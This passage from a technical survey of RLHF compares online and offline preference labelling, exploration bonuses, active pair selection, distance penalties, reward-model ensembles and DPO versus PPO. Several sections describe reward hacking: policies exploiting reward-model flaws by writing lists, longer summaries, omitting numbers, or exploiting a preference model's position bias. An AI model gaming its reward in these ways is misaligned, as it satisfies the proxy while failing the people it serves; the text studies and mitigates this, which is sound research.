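where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If $p$ is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the multipliers are 0.2 for one response and −0.2 for the other. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, changes them to 0.25 and −0.15, so that on balance training reinforces what the policy has just written. The researchers don't explain why this prevents the collapse. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and stopping at an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results.

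The update also includes a KL penalty, which measures distance from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. This slows changes in the policy without tying it to the reference policy.

### What the tenfold gain includes

The information-directed algorithm did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline algorithm did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured performance on 1,000 new prompts as the average probability that the simulator would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

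This tenfold gain comes from several changes. Comparing the periodic and offline algorithms is the best test of fresh labels alone, because the two use the same training procedure and differ mainly in whose responses the simulator labels. The researchers report that the periodic algorithm, like the other two alternatives, did much better than the offline one, which is good evidence that fresh labels helped, at least in simulation.

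The step from periodic to online is harder to interpret. Both models change after every batch, the update includes the nudge, and the policy trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses as well as on random pairs. Any of these could improve the policy without making the labels more informative.

Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms nearly isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. The information-directed algorithm also uses a more complex head for its main score, but the researchers found that this head did not help the other algorithms. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. However, they present the win rates as curves and don't say how many labels the choice of pairs saved on its own, so the tenfold gain can't be credited to either fresh labels or pair selection alone.

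A more basic limitation is that the same simulator supplied the labels and scored the results. A policy can score well by learning the simulator's mistakes, and an algorithm that learns faster from labels will also learn those mistakes faster. The simulator was trained on real human feedback and was much larger than the policy, so its preferences were not trivial to imitate. But its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human choices don't, and were unaffected by fatigue or changing standards.

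The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between algorithms. Extending the curves, they predict that a million labels with the information-directed algorithm would match a billion with the offline one. Setting the two win rates equal gives

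$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{info}}}{a_{\text{info}}}\right)^{b_{\text{info}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$$

The prediction depends heavily on the exponent. If 20,000 labels match 200,000 and a million match a billion, the exponent is about 2.2. With an exponent of 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the data, since a billion labels is 5,000 times the experiment's 200,000 training prompts.

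Asghari and colleagues also say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. Other researchers can test the general approach, but if they fail to match the tenfold gain, they will not know whether the original result was wrong or their version differed in some undisclosed setting.

### Exploration bonuses

Choosing among 16 samples doesn't help if the policy would need 250,000 samples to generate the right response. An exploration bonus changes the training objective to make the policy more likely to generate unfamiliar responses.

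The method that Xie and colleagues propose, called XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Because training minimizes the loss, the new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to generate, leaving more probability for other responses. Each comparison then pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

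The connection with uncertainty comes from the formula behind DPO, in which a response's reward is its implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, the highest value that the KL-penalized objective can reach for the prompt. If the reward of a familiar response stays the same, lowering its probability implies a higher $\beta\log Z(x)$, which amounts to assuming that better responses exist elsewhere. Reinforcement learning theorists call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. The policy then either finds better responses or collects labels on new responses that correct the assumption.

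Xie and colleagues prove that XPO avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$, even when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. Their bound still grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards, a dependence that *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) tries to remove. The proof also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the loss, which nobody can ensure for a large network.

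In practice the improvement was small. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with another model supplying the labels. On the chat benchmarks, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while the same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

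*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) identifies a weakness in the theory behind some bonuses. These bonuses train the reward model to make the best achievable value of the objective as high as possible. With the usual KL penalty, this has no effect on the policy, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt increases the bonus without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. With some other penalties, the bonus even favours responses that the reference policy already generates often. XPO avoids this problem because its practical version directly lowers the probability of those responses.

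Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that favour rare responses by design. With a KL penalty, their best version won 81.0% of comparisons with the starting Mistral model, against 78.4% without a bonus and 79.7% for XPO. On a Llama model, the win rates were 75.0% with their bonus, 73.1% without one and 72.4% for XPO, so XPO did slightly worse than no bonus.

The gains were larger on hard problems, where theory suggests that exploration should matter most. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues kept only mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in two attempts. When models were trained on these problems, adding the bonus raised the average share of test problems solved within 16 attempts from 57% to between 62% and 63%. A program checked the answers, not a learned reward model, so the result shows that bonuses can help a policy find rare correct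 responses, but not that they reduce reward-model error.

XPO's bonus treats a familiar response in the same way whether labellers have compared hundreds like it or none. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the bonus depend on past comparisons. They represent each response by averaging the language model's internal activations over its text and compressing the result to 512 numbers. A pair is then described by the difference between its two vectors, $\psi$. After $t$ comparisons, the uncertainty about a new pair is

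$$b_t=\gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi},\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

The matrix $V_t$ records which kinds of difference labellers have already judged, $\lambda$ keeps it invertible, and $\gamma_t$ scales the uncertainty. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\gamma_t$ are both 1 and 99 past pairs all differed by the same vector of length one. Another such pair has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair that differs by the same length in an entirely new direction has an uncertainty of 1. The method, called DEPO, adds this uncertainty to the estimated reward gap when it calculates its bonus, so a response that has lost a few comparisons still gets some credit for differences that labellers haven't judged.

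After three rounds with the same base model and source of labels, DPO scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 38.2 and DEPO scored 41.6. DEPO also collected more varied pairs, by the researchers' measure. But on new prompts of the kind used in training, its win rate was only slightly higher than DPO's (74.1% against 72.5%), as judged by the same preference model that had supplied the labels.

The two methods also differ in which responses they compare. Xie and colleagues argue that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small, so they take one from the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues got better results when both came from the current policy, with a win rate of 92.5% on general prompts, compared with 91.7% when they paired the previous round's policy with the reference policy. An old policy's response may be so much worse that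 the choice is obvious. But an old response is still useful if the current policy almost always gives the same answer.

### Selecting comparisons from a fixed pool

Developers can also choose informative comparisons without generating new responses. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did this with recordings of simulated robots and traffic. Their system repeatedly selected the most uncertain pair of short clips for labeling and refitted the reward model after each label. It then trained a policy entirely on the recordings. This suits tasks where trying out a half-trained policy would be dangerous or expensive.

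One of their selection rules uses an ensemble's disagreement. If a fraction $p$ of the reward models prefer the first clip, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when they split evenly. The table compares this rule with random selection on the five tasks that the researchers chose because a good reward model made a clear difference. A score of 100 means that the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward:

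| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement estimated by dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Selecting by ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks and lost on the traffic task, although the paper's discussion says it won on all five. Each result is an average of only three runs. Estimating disagreement by dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of a single network, did worse than random selection on four of the five tasks.

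Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many selection methods borrow criteria from classical experimental design that don't account for how preferences work. Their own rules, designed for preference labels, needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets.

If a policy learns to exploit a kind of response that is missing from a fixed pool, no rule for choosing pairs from that pool will reveal the error. The reward models in the Atari experiments failed this way when a new agent found behaviour that nobody had labelled. The pool's advantage over the current policy's output is that it keeps examples of behaviour the policy has stopped producing.

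### Comparisons with random selection

Choosing pairs by uncertainty doesn't always help, even when the policy keeps producing new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose clips for labelling. Ibarz and colleagues continued this work in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, but chose clips at random because they found that the ensemble did no better and slowed the reward model's updates.

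*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the main recent evidence against active selection. Oh and colleagues trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by repeatedly sampling responses, having an AI judge or reward model label some of the pairs, and updating the policy with DPO. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over choosing pairs at random from the same samples, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the current policy's responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random choice to work well.

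But their selection rule was very different from the one in the DeepMind study. It first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A large gap means the implicit reward strongly favours one response, so if the label agrees, $1-p$ is small and the policy learns little. Such a pair is informative mainly when the implicit reward is badly wrong. Ensemble-based selection picks pairs on which several plausible reward models disagree, so the negative result doesn't rule out a gain from that method.

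Using DPO may also matter. When Asghari and colleagues updated their policy without a separate reward model, it improved somewhat on the offline algorithm but did not match their online algorithm.

Active selection did have one benefit in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, where it better preserved the general abilities of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs badly damaged those abilities. With one reward model as judge, average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 12.4 points with random pairs (standard deviation 14.1 between runs) and by only 0.4 with active selection, where the runs hardly differed. The win rate did not reveal the damage, because the policies trained on random pairs could still win most comparisons according to the judge that had labelled their data. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller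 for two other models of similar size.

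## Reducing reward error without new labels

An exploration bonus makes a policy more likely to write unfamiliar responses, on the assumption that someone will label them. If labeling is too slow or expensive, developers can instead keep the policy away from responses that the reward model may score wrongly. They can also refit the reward model to the labels they already have. These methods can stop a policy from getting worse, but they add no information about what people want.

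### Penalties on distance

A KL penalty requires only the reference policy. It makes the policy write fewer unfamiliar responses but leaves the reward model's errors on them unchanged. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model scores A and B correctly at 0 and 1 but gives C, which is worth −2, a score of 4. A policy that always writes C incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln 1{,}000\approx 6.9\beta$, while always writing B incurs $0.9\beta$. C's score is 3 points higher than B's, which outweighs the difference in penalties once $\beta$ falls below about 0.5. A stronger penalty suppresses C, but it also slows the useful move from A to B. No value of $\beta$ gives a true reward above 0.56, although always writing B would give 1.

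Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths to test whether a stronger penalty improves the trade-off between distance and quality. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Early stopping requires some measure of quality other than the proxy score.

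The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy except that, with probability $\epsilon$, it writes a response that has reference probability $q$ and score $R$. This adds about $\epsilon R$ to the average score and at most $\epsilon\ln(1/q)$ to the KL divergence. With heavy tails, $R$ can be arbitrarily large relative to $\ln(1/q)$, so the policy can reach any average score for a tiny penalty while being no better than the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such policies exist. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better.

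Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalizing the squared size of the policy's gradient instead. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the score, where nearly identical responses get very different scores and at least one of those scores is probably wrong. The method beat a KL penalty in several settings, but the paper does not show that it avoids errors without a sharp peak. For example, a reward model that overrates every answer containing a list might have no such peak.

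### Ensembles

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar responses alike, whether or not the reward model scores them correctly. Disagreement among the members of a reward-model ensemble can sometimes indicate which scores are wrong. Developers can use this disagreement to lower scores instead of using it to choose pairs for labelling.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores from five copies of a language model fine-tuned with different random seeds: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

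$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\mathrm{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Suppose four members give C a reward of 4 and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 3, the worst case is −1, and the variance-penalized score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 1. At $\beta=0.5$, using the mean reduces C's share of the optimal policy from 46% to 10%, while using either the worst case or the variance-penalized score reduces it to 0.2% or less.

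Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the training pairs for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, up to $n=12{,}500$, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores prevented over-optimization, but the mean score still led to it when labels were noisy. All three methods improved on the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

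Over-optimization was harder to control with PPO. The two cautious scores reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. The ensemble therefore improved the trade-off between preventing over-optimization and preserving quality, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments a stronger penalty only stopped training sooner.

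How cautious to be is partly a question of how far the policy can move. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three scores from one formula, which for an ensemble is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

The combined score is close to the mean when $\beta$ is large and close to the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. A weaker KL penalty therefore requires more caution when the scores disagree.

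### Errors that all members share

No way of combining scores corrects a mistake that every reward model in the ensemble makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such mistakes using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They also gave the scores a common zero point, because Bradley-Terry training leaves each model's zero point arbitrary and a minimum or median would otherwise be meaningless.

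The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles were also more useful when their members had different pretraining. When reward models of the largest size chose among summaries, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining. A larger reward model, trained on the same kind of data, judged the summaries.

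Even the more varied ensembles had faults in common. After training against one of them, an assistant gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Lists were no more common among preferred answers in that data than among rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

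Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty about close decisions but can miss it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. If every member has learned to add a point per hundred extra words, they all give C a score of 4 and the variance is zero. This helps explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. Averaging removes the kind of error that randomly reversed labels produce, but a feature that correlates with quality in the shared training data can mislead every member.

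### Pessimism where data are thin

Another approach doesn't depend on disagreement. It treats a response as uncertain if the policy writes it much more often than the reference policy did. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient that is closely related to the chi-squared divergence:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

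Lower values mean better coverage. In the example, the coefficient is 2.5 for always writing B and 1,000 for always writing C, a ratio of 400. The KL divergences are 0.9 and 6.9, a ratio of only 7.5.

The coefficient $C^\pi$ limits how much the reward model's error can grow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in the gap between two scores when both responses come from the reference policy. If one response comes from $\pi$ instead, the average absolute error is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. A chi-squared penalty can therefore subtract enough to allow for the error, while a KL penalty may subtract far too little.

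Huang and colleagues add this penalty to DPO by replacing $\log z$, where $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $z+\log z$, which in effect penalizes both divergences. At $\beta=0.5$ in the example, this change lowers C's share from 46% to 0.6% and raises the true reward from −0.46 to 0.63. The danger remains at smaller $\beta$, since C's share rises back to 30% at $\beta=0.01$.

They prove that with $n$ labelled pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

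$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison, $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $V$ limits the gaps between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The learned policy will come close to any policy that the labels cover well, even if other responses have badly wrong scores. DPO has no such guarantee, because its error can depend on the worst-covered policy it could choose.

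The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee if preferences may be circular. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi^*}$ and therefore on how good the well-covered policies are, which a developer doesn't know in advance. In their experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge:

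| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | Win rate with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual settings (top row), the difference is within the margin of error. The penalty mostly protects against training too long or with too small a $\beta$, but does little to raise the best result.

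A developer can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this by fine-tuning, and the policy trained with that reward model performed better without a KL penalty than with one.

### Reweighting the old labels

The importance weighting described earlier changes the reward model instead of discouraging the policy. It weights the loss on each old pair according to the current policy, $\pi_t$:

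$$\mathcal{L}_t(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[w\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Weighting the training data can help when a reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. Ordinary fitting makes the model most accurate on the reference policy's responses, and weighting shifts that accuracy to the current policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* demonstrates this in a two-dimensional problem with a tiny reward network, where refitting with weights led to a nearly optimal policy after three stages.

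In the same study, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained to summarize Reddit posts won 73.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries after three stages, compared with 62.9% for PPO. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. The weights probably contributed little to this gain, because large weights make the fit unstable and the researchers therefore raised each one to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a million times more likely would then count only 1.4% more than before.

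The method also resets the KL penalty's reference policy to the latest policy at each stage. That change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the policy move further in steps. The rest could be chance, because each condition was run only once.

Even exact weights can't make up for missing examples. In the three-response example, a comparison of B with C would get a weight of about 517 under the $\beta=0.5$ policy, against 0.17 for a comparison of A with B. But if the data contain no comparison with C, the large weight has no effect. The theory requires only that the reference policy could have written the response, and language models formally meet this condition because they give every text some positive probability. If the data contained just one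 comparison with C, the fit might depend largely on that label, even if it was wrong.

Some methods use the policy's new responses without asking anyone to judge them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to unlabelled responses from the latest policy and reports faster training and a higher true reward. A model can also generate the missing labels. In the summarization experiment with importance weighting, one such method averaged 57.1%, below ordinary PPO, although its results varied widely between runs.

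### The value of an unlabelled response

Suppose that C is really an excellent response worth 4, so that the reward model was right about it. The old labels compare only A with B, so they would be exactly the same. Any method that relies on them must therefore produce the same policy whether C is excellent or terrible. The table shows the results at $\beta=0.25$:

| Method | Share of C | True reward if C is worth −2 | True reward if C is worth 4 |
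|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 99.7% | −1.99 | 3.99 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Worst-case ensemble, lowest score for C of −1 | Almost none | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| KL penalty, after labels establish C's value | Almost none or 99.7% | 0.97 | 3.99 |

Pessimism is safer when C is bad, but it loses about three points when C is good. Importance weighting is not in the table because no comparison involves C, so the refitted score for C is still a guess. Only the labels lead to a good policy in both cases.

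Huang and colleagues use a similar example, with two rare responses that the dataset may well miss. They conclude that a developer can't expect any method to match the better of the two, only to match a response that the data cover well. Aouad and colleagues' limit on the gain from a fixed number of comparisons also applies regardless of how a developer fits the reward model. But they assume that rewards are independent, which is too strict for real text. Labels on other long, repetitive answers could teach a reward model that C is bad, so a varied fixed dataset can prevent some exploits before they appear.

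It is unclear how many labels these methods save in practice. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compared them with fresh labels on an equal budget. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty but excludes policy training by design. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles still help when the reward model keeps receiving new labels. A simulation could address both questions by giving every run 20,000 labels, either all at the start or half at the start and half on later responses, with and without an ensemble.

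## Fresh responses with a fixed set of labels

Penalties, ensembles, reweighting and one-round RLHF all start from the labels a developer already has. One-round RLHF adds only new responses from the policy, yet it usually produces a better policy than ordinary DPO. Most of the experiments that established this date from 2024, when developers were deciding whether DPO could replace reinforcement learning. The experiments also show that fresh responses can't fix some problems.

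### One loss, two sources of responses

Comparing PPO with DPO changes the loss function along with the source of the responses. Tang and colleagues avoided this by using a single loss for both of their conditions. It comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

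DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, whereas IPO sets a target for the gap. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in these experiments, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the other by $e^5$, or about 148. (The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix gives the form above, which fits the statement that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.)

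In the offline condition, the response pairs came from a fixed dataset. In the online condition, the current policy generated both responses and a frozen proxy preference model chose between them. A preference model takes two responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the fixed dataset, which was also used to train the proxy, and later evaluated the results.

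Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They measured each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, a policy trained online using the gold model to choose between responses.

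Online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference in best win rate was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. In both conditions, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting policy.

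Poor tuning of the offline runs is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried many settings offline and only one online. However, they matched the two conditions on KL divergence but not on compute, and an online policy has to generate about 128,000 new pairs over 4,000 steps.

### Why more or better data did not close the gap

One possible explanation is that online training covers a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's choices, as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. Shuffling it keeps the same responses and labels, but the policy no longer trains on each pair at the stage of training when it was generated.

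The shuffled data did little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they did nearly as well as online training. Shuffling made results worse only when it put the pairs far out of order. The responses evidently have to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself.

The researchers also built offline datasets from the responses of partly and fully trained online policies. The gold model labelled pairs of these responses, so the offline policy learned from better labels than the online policy received.

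| Pairs for offline training | Labels from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Gold model | Hard to beat |
| All pairs from an online run, shuffled | Proxy model | Little better than the original, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Both responses from the final online policy | Gold model | Barely better than the starting policy |
| Online policy at step 800 against step 4,000 | Gold model | Worse than pairs with a response from the starting policy |
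| Starting policy against online policy at step 800 | Gold model | Similar to the original, depending on the dataset |

Training went best when at least one response in each pair resembled what the starting policy would write. High-quality responses did not help, and neither did a large difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. The original dataset's responses resemble the starting policy's because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that policy on them. Many public preference datasets contain responses from unrelated models, so offline training may do worse in practice than it did here.

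How much the order matters depends partly on the loss. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the policy on only the preferred response in each pair. With this method, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. IPO also lowers the probability of the rejected response, which probably teaches a policy little if it would never have written that response.

### Ordering pairs and writing responses

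The offline policies learned the task their loss trains, correctly ordering 60% to 70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset by implicit reward. The online policies stayed at around 50%, which is chance level, but still wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues also found little relation between accuracy and win rate among the offline runs.

A policy can rank a pair of responses correctly without becoming more likely to write the better one. During training, the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely in every condition, and the drop was largest offline. The loss still improves as long as the likelihood of the rejected responses falls by more. The lost probability moves to other responses, which can include ones that no label covers.

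Making the policy larger narrowed the gap but didn't close it. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training on two of the three datasets tested. Training on ordinary offline data caught up more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether the gap would eventually disappear.

### The preference model's growing errors

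The frozen preference model was more accurate than either kind of policy at ordering the pairs from an online run, so the policies could learn from its labels. But its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the labelled responses. Each measurement used only 64 pairs and could easily be off by 5 percentage points, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Tang and colleagues think the decline partly explains why online training eventually makes the policy worse. Larger policies reached their best win rate at a similar KL divergence, which also suggests that the preference model limited the win rate.

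The preference model's output depended slightly on which of the two responses came first, and online training exploited even this small bias. The researchers had to run the model on both orders of each pair and compare the results.

On-policy sampling therefore makes better use of old labels without curing out-of-distribution error.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

The advantage of a separate reward model is clearest on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, 2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same preference pairs, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each ordered new pairs correctly.

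On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the comparisons, so the two were about equal. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Across five kinds of shift, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Those datasets differed in several ways at once, so the researchers also changed one thing at a time. In one test, they switched from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the prompts but used responses from two versions of Llama 3, before and after further preference training. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. The second test is more relevant here because a policy's responses also change as it trains.

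A gap of a few points in accuracy between the reward models made a larger difference once a policy trained on their scores. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a 10.1% win rate on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO and gave it two more rounds of DPO on its own responses, without collecting new labels. The win rate rose to 13.9% when the explicit reward model ranked the responses, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward ranked them. The result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that fresh responses help little unless the model scoring them generalizes better than the policy's own implicit reward.

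### DPO against PPO

The comparison that attracted the most attention in 2024 was between two whole methods, PPO and DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming contests. They had first looked for the settings that matter most to PPO, such as large batches and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. The result shows that well-tuned PPO was better than DPO at the time, but the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the advantage to fresh responses alone.

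Their theoretical argument is that DPO may favour responses that appear in no labelled pair. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, if the labels compare only A with B, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. At $\beta=0.5$, with unlimited labels, the loss is lowest when B is 4.9 times as likely as A. A policy that writes A 17% of the time and B 83% of the time has this ratio, but so does one that writes A 1.7% of the time, B 8.3% of the time and C the remaining 90%.

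Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can produce also minimizes DPO's loss, and that DPO's loss has other minimizers that PPO cannot produce. The second result depends on an unrealistic assumption in their counterexample, that the reference policy never writes the unlabelled response C, so no reward could make PPO choose it. Real language models give every text some probability, so a reward model could fit the labels perfectly and still score C high enough for PPO to write it 90% of the time.

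In practice, PPO and DPO differ in whether anything during training discourages C. Under PPO, the policy generates C, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty applies to it. If the reward model gives C a sensible score, training suppresses it. DPO's training pairs contain no information about C. With on-policy sampling, the probability of C in effect depends on the reward model's guess instead of on how DPO happens to fit its training pairs, which is an improvement only when the guess is good.

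Xu and colleagues saw this in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unlabelled responses too highly, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from favouring them.

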